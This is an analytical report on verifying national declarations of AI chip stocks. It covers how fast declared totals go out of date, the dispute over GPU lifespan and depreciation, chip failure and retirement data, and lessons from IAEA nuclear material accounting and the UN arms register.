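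The common claim that national stocks of AI chips double every year is about right for China at its recent pace, but it understates growth in the United States.

### How a declaration ages

The calculations from here on are original and do not come from Epoch AI or the ministry. They need only the growth factor g, the number by which a stock's capacity is multiplied in a year. If a stock grows at a steady rate, then t months after a declaration

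true stock = declared stock × g^(t/12)

To find out when the true stock is 25 percent above the declared one, set g^(t/12) equal to 1.25 and solve for t:

t = 12 × ln 1.25 ÷ ln g

The table uses three values of g: 2 for the common assumption, 2.5 for the growth of worldwide sales since 2024, and 3.3 for their average growth since 2022.

| | g = 2 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ÷ declared stock after 1 month | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
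| After 3 months | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| After 6 months | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.82 |
| After 12 months | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| Months until the true stock is 10% higher | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Months until the true stock is 25% higher | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

If states exchanged declarations every six months, as under New START, the declared figure would be too low by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 just before the next exchange. To keep the gap within 25 percent, states would have to report about every 3.9 months at g = 2 and every 2.2 months at g = 3.3. Quarterly reporting would be frequent enough at the lower growth rate but not at the higher one.

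These intervals start on the date the figures describe, not the date the other side receives them. If officials need three weeks to compile a total, as China's ministry does, the interval between reports has to be three weeks shorter, which leaves about 3.2 months at g = 2 and 1.6 months at g = 3.3. The ministry's total for September was about 5 percent too low when it came out on 20 October, if the stock was still growing at the year's average rate. If the next total appears around 21 January, the actual stock will by then be 22 to 32 percent above the September figure. The lower number assumes the pace of 2026 so far, and the higher one assumes the pace of the whole year.

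The formula assumes smooth growth, but chips arrive in large batches. xAI plans to expand its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis to about 1.4 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. A site of that size would raise the United States' end-2025 total by about 10 percent, but it would raise the total of a country with 2 million H100e by 70 percent. That country's declaration could become badly wrong within weeks, so the case for reporting large arrivals as they happen is stronger for countries with small stocks.

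The recipient can still correct an old figure for expected growth. If American analysts think that China's stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, they can multiply a six-month-old total by 1.58. If the real growth factor turns out to be 2, their corrected figure is 12 percent too high, and if it is 3.3, it is 13 percent too low. Either error is much smaller than the error in the uncorrected total. But the correction works only while the other state keeps to the trend, so it fails in a sudden build-up, which is what a rival would most want to know about.

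### How old the stock is

The same growth factor determines how much of the stock is new. If nobody retires any chips, then everything a state held two years ago is still there. It made up the whole stock then, but the stock has since grown by a factor of g², so it is now only 1/g² of the total. The rest arrived in the last two years:

share installed in the last two years = 1 − g^(−2)

The share of capacity from the previous two years is 75 percent at g = 2, 84 percent at g = 2.5 and 91 percent at g = 3.3. In Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, about 94 percent of the capacity sold by September 2025 dated from the previous two years. This is slightly higher than the formula's result for g = 3.3, partly because sales grew faster than that rate in the earlier period and partly because the estimates leave out chips from before 2022.

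At g = 2, chips more than four years old make up only 6 percent of the capacity, and at g = 3.3 less than 1 percent. A state that had retired all of these chips but still counted them would be more accurate than a state whose declaration was two months old. This holds only while growth continues. If purchases leveled off, the stock would age, and the dispute over how long chips last would matter more.

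### Delivered chips and working chips

The declared total also depends on whether a state counts chips when they are sold, delivered or working. Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a company that builds servers, some time before the final customer receives them. The customer then has to install the servers and connect them to power and cooling. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it said it needed only weeks.

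Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025. If chips start work one quarter after their sale, about 16 million H100e were operating by then. With a delay of two quarters, only about 12 million were. Two states with identical purchases could therefore truthfully declare 20 million and 12 million on the same date, if one counted all purchased chips and the other counted only working ones. When chips start work three months after delivery, counting only working chips has the same effect as submitting a three-month-old list of deliveries.

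The delay between delivery and installation can also change, which would make the figures hard to interpret. Suppose a country's deliveries grow 2.5 times a year and its operators cut installation from three months to three weeks. The country would end up with about 19 percent more working chips than without the change, even though it bought no extra chips. A rival that saw only the working total might mistake this for a build-up. A shortage of electricity could instead leave chips in storage for months, and the working total would not include this reserve, which the owner could switch on later.

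A compute declaration could give two totals for the same date, one for chips delivered and one for chips in operation. New START similarly had separate limits for deployed launchers and for all launchers. Officials could check the delivery total against suppliers' invoices and shipping records, while the total in operation would be closer to what a state could use at once.

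## How long AI chips last and the dispute over depreciation

The growth calculations above assumed that nobody retires chips. The resulting error depends on how long operators keep chips in use, and published estimates range from one to ten years. Most of the debate has come from stock market investors, who want to know how fast a chip loses its value. A state compiling a compute declaration needs to know when the owner retires the chip, which may be many years later.

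### Burry's charge and the replies

A company that buys an expensive machine spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use it. Each year's share of the cost is the depreciation, and the number of years is the machine's accounting life. A longer accounting life means a smaller annual expense and a higher reported profit.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the largest technology companies of depreciating their hardware over too many years. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, quotes him as calling this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies spread the hardware's cost over four to six years, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), while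 Burry thinks its real economic life is closer to two or three. His argument is about economic life, so it could hold even if the chips kept working for longer. Shaffer (2026), in the business-school teaching case *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate*, asks whether a chip that works for a decade can become economically obsolete in two years.

Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they have seen them last and stay in use that long. The research firm Alpine Macro also thought the fears were overstated, Fortune (2025) reported. In October 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang went further and put a GPU's life at eight years or more, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026). Tagliaferri's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reported that Elon Musk agreed with Huang that AI chips keep their value. Microsoft's chief executive,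 Satya Nadella, also disagrees with Burry, and Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) cites his remark in November that better software extends the useful life of old hardware. None of the three executives is neutral, since Huang sells these chips and Musk and Nadella run companies that buy them in bulk.

Suppose a company pays $40,000 for a chip and its share of the server and network, and expects the equipment to be worth nothing at the end of its useful life.

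| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Expense in each of years 1 to 3 | $13,333 | $6,667 |
| Expense in each of years 4 to 6 | $0 | $6,667 |
| Value left in the accounts after year 3 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total expense | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The total expense is the same, but the six-year schedule moves $20,000 of it from the first three years to the next three. If the company scraps the chip after three years, it has to record the remaining $20,000 as a loss all at once. Burry in effect predicts many such losses.

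### What the companies' accounts show

Companies commonly used to depreciate servers over three or four years, and most now use five or six, according to Cooper. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, found that the big cloud companies had settled on about six years by 2023, although Amazon used five for its servers and Microsoft's annual report gave only a range of two to six. The companies made these changes before most of their AI spending, so the lives they now apply to AI chips are based largely on experience with ordinary servers.

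In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the "increased pace of technology development", especially in AI. It also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta instead extended the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years, which substantially reduced its depreciation for 2025.

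Cooper disagrees with some critics who saw the contrast as proof that companies choose whatever life suits their profits. Under accounting rules, a machine's life is how long its owner expects to use it, and two owners may have different plans for the same machine. An owner that plans to sell early should also subtract the expected resale price from the cost. If the company in the example meant to sell its chip for $16,000 after three years, it would record $8,000 a year, not much more than the $6,667 under the six-year plan. National Law Review adds that US accounting rules treat a change to a machine's expected life as a revised estimate, not the correction of an error. Cooper does think the rules have weaknesses and that depreciation in the early years may well be too low.

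An official could learn little from these figures about how many chips are still running. They are forecasts, and they cover broad classes of equipment, because US rules don't require companies to depreciate a server's chips separately from its longer-lasting parts. A chip can keep working for years after its book value reaches zero. Companies also record assets before they are in use. According to National Law Review, the cloud companies had more than $100 billion of assets under construction in late 2025, and depreciation on these starts only when they enter service.

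### How often chips fail

According to a widely repeated claim, heavy use wears out a data center GPU in one to three years. Sayers (2026) repeated it as recently as August in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces it to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The software engineer Sean Goedecke also doubts the quotation, because an architect who knew how fast Google's chips failed could have given the rate.

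Another common figure is an annual failure rate of 9 percent, which people derive from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large language model. The training run used 16,384 H100s and stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days. According to Zeoli, faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stoppages and faulty GPU memory caused 72. At that rate, there would be about nine such stoppages a year for every hundred chips.

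But Meta was counting interruptions, which may not all have required replacing a chip. The chips in a training run work in lockstep, so a fault in one can halt the whole job, even if that chip is usable again minutes later. The share of failures that a restart fixes varies a lot. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which a restart on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the software fixed 73 percent. The true number of dead chips in Meta's run was probably well below 220, but we can't tell how far below from the published count.

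The best direct evidence comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) examines Delta's error logs and counts the chips that staff replaced.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replaced per year | 0.36% | 0.82% |

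Delta's staff thus replaced one A100 for about every 3,700 critical errors. Resetting the chip or restarting the server clears most errors, though this can take time, and one memory fault put a server out of action for 19 hours. The chips can also replace a faulty row of memory cells with one of 512 spare rows at the next reset. The two H100s that staff replaced had memory errors that this mechanism failed to fix, and the four A100s they replaced would no longer start.

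If H100s kept failing at Delta's rate, fewer than 5 percent would need replacing in six years, but six replacements are a small basis for such a forecast. The 95 percent confidence interval for the annual rate runs from 0.1 to 0.9 percent for the A100 and from 0.1 to 3 percent for the H100. Delta's conditions were also fairly gentle. Liquid cooling kept the average temperature at 40°C or below, and the A100s were busy only 51 percent of the time and the H100s 41 percent. The figures leave out an initial test period in which staff replaced faulty hardware and errors were about ten times as frequent. After that period, Cui and colleagues found no clear upward trend in error rates, so the A100s showed no sign of wearing out in two and a half years, though they may do so later.

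More heavily used chips also seem to last. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran 27,756 V100s, an Nvidia model from 2017, at more than 80 percent utilization for five and a half years. Only 0.4 percent of them ever had a double-bit error, a serious type of memory error, according to Zeoli.

IBM has reported that 2 to 5 percent of the hardware in its AI clusters fails each month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and many of the failures need repair by the manufacturer. Over a year, this is at least 29 times Delta's replacement rate for H100s, but IBM's figure includes machines that are repaired and returned to use. Neither a repair nor the replacement of a failed chip with another of the same model changes the declared total, although a register that listed serial numbers would need an update after a replacement.

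Chip makers and operators are also fixing some of the causes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a newer training job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run, assuming eight chips to a server. In the newer job, faults in the GPU's computing circuits had dropped from the leading cause to fourth, with 7 percent of interruptions, and memory was now first, with 23 percent. Cui and colleagues likewise found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as frequent on each H100 as on each A100, probably because the H100 has more than twice as much memory. If newer chips do have shorter lives, memory is the most likely reason.

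### When operators retire chips

If so few chips break, most must leave service because their owners choose to remove them. The large clouds have retired three older GPU models for reasons other than failure, and later than Burry's argument would suggest. Google shut down its last rental machines with the P100, a GPU from the generation before the V100, on 21 September 2026. Microsoft's Azure had retired the V100 a year earlier, a month after Nvidia dropped the chip from a new version of its programming software. Zeoli puts the P100's age at retirement at nine years and the V100's at eight, and says that the older K80 left both clouds at about seven.

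These ages are counted from a chip model's launch, so they overstate the service life of chips that cloud providers bought later. A V100 installed two years after launch would have served six years, not eight. But a provider that stops renting out a chip may keep using it internally or sell it.

Google's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. In February 2026 the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said AWS had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke. Amazon's $920 million charge shows that it retired some other equipment early. Neither company has published retirement figures that would let outsiders check these statements.

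The operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, have less reason to exaggerate how long their chips last. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Jean Zay's GPUs are busy 85 to 94 percent of the time for five to six years. The operators then move them to lighter work for several more years, and the study assumes a total life of ten years. Public laboratories can't replace their machines as often as Google can, so their chips may well stay in use longer than average.

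By contrast, *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on building cheap systems from discarded hardware, says that data centers plan to phase out many of their GPUs after about three years to make room for newer ones. It also shows that millions of these chips reach the second-hand market and that their new owners can run AI models on them. If a cloud company sells its old chips to a university in the same country, a count by location shouldn't change, but a sale abroad is an export. In both cases, the chips stay in use after their first owner retires them.

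Companies also move chips to different work as the chips age. TheCUBE Research describes a typical sequence in an analysis on SiliconANGLE. A chip trains large models for a year or two, because only the newest chips are competitive for training. In its third and fourth years it mostly runs finished models for users, and after that it does less demanding work. Someone who looked only at training could conclude that chips last only two years.

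### Rents and resale prices

An owner has a reason to keep a chip as long as it brings in more than it costs to run. AWS charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020. By September 2026 the price was between $1.02 and $1.58, according to Zeoli, a fall of about 18 percent a year. Electricity and space cost about $0.40 an hour, so a six-year-old A100 still earns roughly three times its running cost. If rents kept falling at that rate, they would reach $0.40 in another five to seven years. In August, CoreWeave signed a customer contract for A100s that runs to 2029.

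Burry has a stronger case on how quickly the income falls. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. He expects it to earn about $12,000 in each of the next three. Half of the six-year income therefore arrives in the first two years, while depreciation stays at $6,667 a year. Lenders seem to plan for this, since they want loans secured on GPUs repaid within three to five years.

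Prices haven't fallen steadily. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, when no capacity was left for customers without a contract. Resale prices have also swung. In December 2025, National Law Review cited reports that H100s sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. In October 2026, HardverFokusz.hu, citing the data firm Silicon Data, reported that used A100s and H100s were worth more than expected and that B200s sold for 158 percent of their original price.

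Old chips are staying in use partly because new ones are scarce. If demand for AI fell sharply, rents could drop below running costs, and operators might switch off several years' worth of old chips within months. A shortage of electricity or floor space could also shorten service lives, even if rents stayed high. One B200 has the capacity of about eight A100s, so an operator that can't get more power may remove A100s that still make money to make room for B200s. But new chips often don't fit old buildings. Rajgopal notes that they may need different power supplies and cooling, which gives the owner of an old building a reason to keep the old chips.

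### Rajgopal's rebuild of Meta's fleet

Companies could settle much of the dispute by publishing which chips they still run. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, set out in November 2026 to see how much an outsider can learn without that information, and reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data. He picked Meta because it has disclosed more than its rivals about its chip counts, and its figures are easier to interpret because it doesn't rent computing power to other companies. His assumptions are in a public spreadsheet.

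Any such reconstruction has to estimate how many chips the company bought each year and how long each year's purchases stay in service. Public statements contain some information about purchases but very little about retirements, so the analyst has to assume a service life. This limits what the result can prove about how long chips last.

Rajgopal thinks the public debate mixes up three questions: whether companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years, whether they spend enough to keep up with competitors, and whether the investment earns more than the cost of capital. Evidence that a chip still runs after eight years doesn't settle any of them. He also distinguishes several ways to value a chip, which can give very different results. An A100 cost about $12,000 new, judging by the prices in *DumpsterCluster*, and sold for about $1,900 second-hand in March 2026. An equal amount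 of new capacity would have cost about $5,400 at Epoch AI's 2025 price for a B300. A company that bought an A100 in 2020 and depreciated it over five years would value it at zero in its accounts by March 2026. A compute declaration would count it as 0.32 H100e regardless of its age.

In a shorter version of the article for Forbes, Rajgopal called for a fleet table that investors could audit. A useful table would show how many chips of each model the company bought each year, and how many from each year's purchases it had retired and how many were still in use. Outsiders could then calculate service lives instead of assuming them. A government could also use the audited tables to compile its declaration if they separated domestic chips from those abroad.

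### What the dispute changes in a national total

For a national total, the gap between three years and six matters much less than the argument among investors suggests, at least while stocks grow quickly. The calculations below are again original. Suppose that inflows grow by a constant factor g each year and that every chip stays in service for exactly L years. The chips that a state retires this year are the ones that arrived L years ago, when inflows were smaller by a factor of g^L:

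retirements = inflows × g^(−L)

The stock follows from the age formula in the previous section. Without retirements, chips more than L years old would make up g^(−L) of the total, and retirements remove exactly this share:

stock = everything ever acquired × (1 − g^(−L))

To compare a life of six years with a life of three, divide one stock by the other:

(1 − g^(−6)) ÷ (1 − g^(−3)) = 1 + g^(−3)

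| | g = 1.2 | g = 1.5 | g = 2 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all chips still in service, L = 3 | 42% | 70% | 87.5% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Share of all chips still in service, L = 6 | 67% | 91% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Increase in the stock if L is 6 instead of 3 | 58% | 30% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| Months of growth that add as much | 30 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

At g = 2, doubling the assumed life adds 12.5 percent to the total, as much as the stock grows in two months. At g = 3.3, it adds about as much as the stock grows in eight days. Assuming six years instead of Burry's two makes a larger difference, raising the total by 31 percent at g = 2 and by 10 percent at g = 3.3. Going from six years to Huang's eight would add only about 1 percent at g = 2.

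Fast growth can make AI chips look more durable than missile launchers. If a state's stock of chips doubles every year and each chip lasts six years, the chips it retires in a year equal 1.6 percent of the stock it held at the start of that year, compared with 2 percent for a force of launchers that last 50 years.

The growth rates in the previous section imply that service life matters more for China's total than for America's. At the roughly 3.5-fold annual growth of the largest American companies, total capacity is about 2 percent higher if chips last six years rather than three. The difference is 15 percent at China's 2026 pace of 1.9-fold, and would be 39 percent at the 37 percent annual growth implied by the Chinese ministry's 2030 target. Chinese operators may also keep their chips longer, because export controls make it hard for them to buy the best replacements. Service life also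 matters more for the number of chips than for their capacity, because the number grows more slowly. At the worldwide growth rates for the year to September 2025, the difference is 11 percent for the number of chips and 3 percent for capacity.

In company accounts, growth has the opposite effect and makes the assumed life of a chip matter more. If spending doubles every year, switching from a six-year accounting life to a three-year one raises annual depreciation by 78 percent. If spending is constant, the switch makes no difference in the long run, because the company charges twice as much a year for each chip but has only half as many still on its books. Spending is now growing fast, so the chip lives that investors are arguing about greatly affect profits but have little effect on a count of chips.

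This would change if purchases leveled off. Suppose a state's inflows double every year until they reach 1 million H100e, and then stay there.

| End of | Stock if chips last 3 years (millions of H100e) | Stock if chips last 6 years (millions of H100e) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 1.75 | 1.97 | 12.5% |
| 1 year later | 2.50 | 2.94 | 17.5% |
| 2 years later | 3.00 | 3.88 | 29% |
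| 3 years later | 3.00 | 4.75 | 58% |
| 5 years later | 3.00 | 6.00 | 100% |

After three years of level purchases, an official with correct figures for inflows but the wrong service life could misestimate the total by more than half. A cap on AI chips could cause purchases to level off, so an agreement to cap them, which a declaration might lead to, would need careful reporting of retirements. Real chips don't all retire at the same age. In a slump, many would be retired at once, and the actual total could fall well below what the formula predicts.

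Uncertainty about service life also gives a state a way to cheat. If its chips last six years but it removes them from its declaration after three, it hides 11 percent of its stock at g = 2 and 37 percent at g = 1.2. The other side could demand proof of destruction. It could also check rental prices. As long as six-year-old A100s rent for three times their running cost, it would have reason to doubt a state that says it has scrapped large numbers of three-year-old chips.

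## Nuclear material accounts and the UN arms register

A state that removes working chips from its declaration is making a false entry in an account, and nuclear inspectors already have a method for finding such entries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used it since the 1970s to check that civilian uranium and plutonium don't end up in bombs. Its staff use a country's reports to calculate how much material should be there, then compare that with how much is there. Since 1993, governments have also reported their imports and exports of major weapons to a United Nations register. Nobody inspects those weapons, and countries don't have to say how many they started with, so the register shows where weapons went but not how many each country has.

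### How the nuclear accounts work

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the accounting rules and is the template for the agency's agreements with countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The treaty doesn't require its five nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, to accept these rules. Those two countries, the most likely partners in a compute declaration, have therefore never had to open all their civilian nuclear material to this kind of audit.

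A country must first send a full inventory of its nuclear material as of the last day of the month in which its agreement takes effect. The inventory is due within 30 days of that date. If the agreement takes effect on 10 March, the inventory describes 31 March and is due by 30 April. The accounts exclude ore and mines, and uranium enters them once it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. A compute declaration would need a similar starting point, perhaps when hardware leaves the factory or when it is delivered.

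After that, the country files inventory change reports, which list the date, origin and destination of each batch that came in or went out. Each report is due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened, so a delivery on 1 January may not appear until 2 March. Every six months the IAEA sends the country a statement from the IAEA's own ledger, which lets both sides look for mistakes.

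Large international transfers need earlier notice. An exporting country normally has to tell the IAEA at least two weeks before it prepares a shipment of more than one "effective kilogram". An importing country has to tell the IAEA no later than the day it takes responsibility for the material. The effective kilogram is a weighted unit, much like the H100e. One effective kilogram is 1 kilogram of plutonium, about 1.2 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or 400 kilograms enriched to 5 percent. The IAEA adds up small shipments between the same two states over three months, so countries can't avoid the rule by splitting a large shipment.

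The IAEA sets thresholds in effective kilograms but keeps its accounts in actual weight, with plutonium and enriched uranium in grams and less sensitive material, such as natural uranium, in kilograms. A chip account could similarly record the number of each model and convert the counts to H100e afterward. If negotiators later decided that memory mattered more than 8-bit operations, they could recalculate every old total without a recount.

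Finally, the operator of each plant periodically measures or counts everything on site, usually once a year. The country reports the result within 30 days, and inspectors check it. The IAEA calls any gap between the books and the count "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing count

A positive result means that something is missing, and a negative one means that the operator has more than the books imply.

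### A year of chips

The same calculation works for chips. In this invented example, a country counts its chips on 1 January and again on 31 December.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening count | 1,000,000 |
| Arrivals | + 900,000 |
| Retirements | − 60,000 |
| Exports | − 40,000 |
| Closing stock implied by the books | 1,800,000 |
| Closing count | 1,785,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 15,000 |

The 15,000 missing chips are only 0.8 percent of the implied stock, but nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. There could be an innocent explanation. The country receives about 2,500 chips a day, so if its officials recorded chips when suppliers shipped them and delivery takes six days, about 15,000 would have been in transit on 31 December. Operators might also have scrapped chips without reporting it, or somebody might have entered a delivery twice. Or the chips might be in a data center that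 the country hasn't declared.

A surplus would also need explaining. If inspectors found 1,815,000 chips, the country would have obtained 15,000 from a source it hadn't reported, and the same source might be supplying hidden sites.

The IAEA also adds up the differences over several years, because a small loss that recurs every year is more suspicious than one that reverses. If purchases were steady, a shortage caused by chips in transit would reverse the following year, when those chips arrived and were counted as a surplus. But if purchases double every year, the number in transit on 31 December doubles too, so an honest country's cumulative shortage would keep growing. To avoid this, officials could record chips only on arrival or list those in transit separately.

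The monthly reports would keep a chip ledger more current than a six-monthly exchange would, but the ledger would still lag. If every report arrived on its last permitted day, the other side's information would always be one to two months old. The true stock would then exceed the ledger by 6 to 12 percent at a growth factor of 2, and by 10 to 22 percent at 3.3. At the end of a six-monthly cycle, the corresponding gaps would be 41 and 82 percent. Advance notice of large imports would shrink the lag further, but it wouldn't cover chips made at home.

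Inspectors can't wait for the reports when they check a count. In the example, 75,000 chips arrive in a month, five times the number missing. IAEA inspectors deal with this by updating the books on site from the plant's own records before comparing the books with the stock.

### Numbered items and bulk material

Some nuclear material comes as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, and some comes in bulk, as powder, gas or liquid. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) expects no difference between the books and the count at a plant that handles only intact items, and any difference needs investigation. It considers some difference normal at a plant that handles bulk material, because every measurement has an error and material sticks to pipes and filters.

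For a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 percent. If the plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, the standard deviation is about 10 kilograms, which is more than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors can test whether a shortage is too large for measurement error to explain, but a thief who took small amounts over time could keep the shortage within that error.

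Chips are separate items, so this problem largely disappears. A chip is either present or missing, and it doesn't turn into anything else, whereas a reactor uses up uranium and makes plutonium without anything crossing the plant's boundary. If the accounts list serial numbers, officials can also find out which chips are missing and where they were last recorded. With totals alone, a shortage of 15,000 could be 40,000 missing chips partly offset by 25,000 unrecorded ones, which officials could discover only by comparing the serial numbers in the accounts with those of the chips found.

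Serial numbers also make sampling possible. Suppose the operators claim to have all 1,800,000 chips and inspectors pick serial numbers at random from their list. If 15,000 of the chips aren't there, a sample of about 360 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1,000 are missing, the inspectors need to look for about 5,400 chips to have the same chance. Both samples are manageable compared with a full count. The 1972 template already provides for random sampling, but sampling from a list can't detect chips that aren't on it.

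Chips are difficult to count because there are so many of them and because of how they are used. To read a serial number, inspectors would have to open a server or trust software that the operator controls. Chips also give off no detectable radiation, so a box of them in a warehouse looks much like a box of any other electronics. Data centers also keep receiving chips while inspectors count. A stock that doubles every year grows by 2.7 percent in two weeks, over three times the discrepancy in the example. Inspectors would need to count every site as of the same date and require operators to report any chips moved during the count. Otherwise, inspectors might count the same chips in two buildings.

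Seals could save some of this work. Some power reactors now run for 18 months without refueling, so an annual check may fall while the core is closed. Inspectors then rely on the seal they put on it earlier and check the fuel the next time the core is open. Inspectors could seal racks of chips in the same way, but technicians would often break the seals because hardware in AI clusters needs frequent repair.

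Many chips are in small batches at universities, hospitals and offices. The IAEA has a similar problem with laboratories that hold a few grams of uranium, and it lets a country group them in one "catch-all" account. The agency can also draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive part of a plant, so that inspectors track what enters and leaves without learning what happens inside. A company with a secret data hall might accept the same arrangement.

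### Retired, stored and military material

Under the nuclear rules, a country can't end inspections of its material simply by calling it waste. The IAEA must first determine that the material has been used up, has been diluted until it is useless, or has become practically impossible to recover. A similar rule for chips would require proof of destruction, such as the shredded remains or a record from a recycling plant that inspectors trusted.

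The IAEA has an intermediate category, "retained waste", for waste that nobody can recover now but somebody might later. This waste leaves the plant's inventory but stays in storage under the agency's supervision. Unplugged chips in a warehouse could go into a similar category, separate from both working and destroyed chips.

Military use is harder to account for. A country can withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military purpose, such as fuel for a submarine. It must tell the IAEA the total amount and composition of that material, but doesn't have to reveal classified details of the activity. States could agree to declare military chips on the same terms, as a total without locations. Other states would have no way to verify that total, though, and civilian chips could be hidden in it.

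The IAEA must also keep what it learns confidential, so other governments see its conclusions about a country but not the country's accounts. In a compute declaration between two states, each would give its figures directly to its rival. Companies might cooperate more readily with a neutral agency, but the US and Chinese governments would then have to trust its staff.

### What a balanced account can miss

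Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers these accounts as a precedent for checking AI chips. Both systems have to cover a country's whole stock of something that has civilian and military uses and is mostly held outside the armed forces. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large data centers would be at or below what states already accept for nuclear inspections. He also notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, so asking them to disclose the locations of data centers might not be an impossible demand. But he expects governments to tolerate less intrusion for AI as long as they consider it a less serious security problem than nuclear weapons.

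Nuclear inspections have also had serious failures. The IAEA originally concentrated on facilities that countries had declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Inspectors can now investigate suspicious sites more easily, often after a tip from an intelligence agency. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system.

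Accounting alone couldn't have caught these programs. Suppose the country in the example also made 100,000 chips at an undeclared factory and installed them in an undeclared data center. Those chips would be missing from both the arrivals and the closing count, so the shortage would still be 15,000. A country that wants to hide chips therefore takes less risk by keeping them out of the accounts from the start than by diverting recorded chips, which leaves a gap.

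A chip account would be most useful against concealment if it began with factory production records. Every chip would then have an opening entry, and a state could hide one only by falsifying those records or removing the chip later. Either would leave evidence that inspectors could find. Imported chips already have such an entry in the seller's records.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

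The UN General Assembly set up its Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991 to help governments notice dangerous build-ups of weapons. It covers seven categories of major weapons: tanks, armored vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Countries can also report small arms. Reporting is voluntary. The UN publishes the reports, so anyone can read them, unlike nuclear accounts.

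Each country is supposed to report its imports and exports for the previous year by 31 May. By then, the oldest transfers in the report are 17 months old and the newest are five months old. That delay may be tolerable for warships, but in those five months a stock of chips would grow by a third if it doubled every year, and by nearly two-thirds if it grew by a factor of 3.3 every year.

The General Assembly requests figures on transfers but only invites countries to add what they hold and what they buy from their own factories. This is partly because the Register followed a UN study of how to make international transfers more open. Holdings are also more sensitive. In a review by experts from 15 governments, the United Nations (2016) acknowledged that some countries saw a security risk in disclosing them. A transfer is probably easier to disclose because another government already knows about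 it, while possibly no one outside a country knows how many missiles are in its depots.

The founding resolution treated this as a temporary arrangement until the Register could be expanded, but it has lasted 35 years. In February, the UN's disarmament office still described reports on holdings and domestic production as voluntary (UNODA, 2026).

The omission favors countries with arms industries. A participating country has to list 100 tanks it buys abroad but not 100 tanks it builds at home. In 2016 the experts considered whether countries stayed away because they thought this discriminatory. They also examined a proposal to request figures on domestic procurement on the same terms as transfers. Few countries volunteer these figures. An average of ten a year did so from 2012 to 2015, down from 21 a year in the previous four years. About 25 countries disclosed their holdings in 2013 and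 again in 2015.

A chip register with the same rules would treat the United States and China unequally. Most of the AI chips that American companies use come from factories in Taiwan, so import reports would reveal most of what the United States adds. China's leading source is now Huawei, whose domestic output would not be counted. American negotiators would have good reason to insist on including domestic production.

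### Who reports

Participation in the Register has never been close to complete. The table gives the number of reports in selected years. In a nil report, a country states that it neither imported nor exported any of the listed weapons. The UN gives nil reports as percentages, so their numbers here are approximate.

| Year | Reports | Nil reports | Reports with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 113 | 60 | 53 |
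| 2012 | 52 | 13 | 39 |
| 2013 | 69 | 23 | 46 |
| 2014 | 59 | 18 | 41 |
| 2015 | 54 | 14 | 40 |
| 2023 | 74 | | |
| 2024 | 71 | | |
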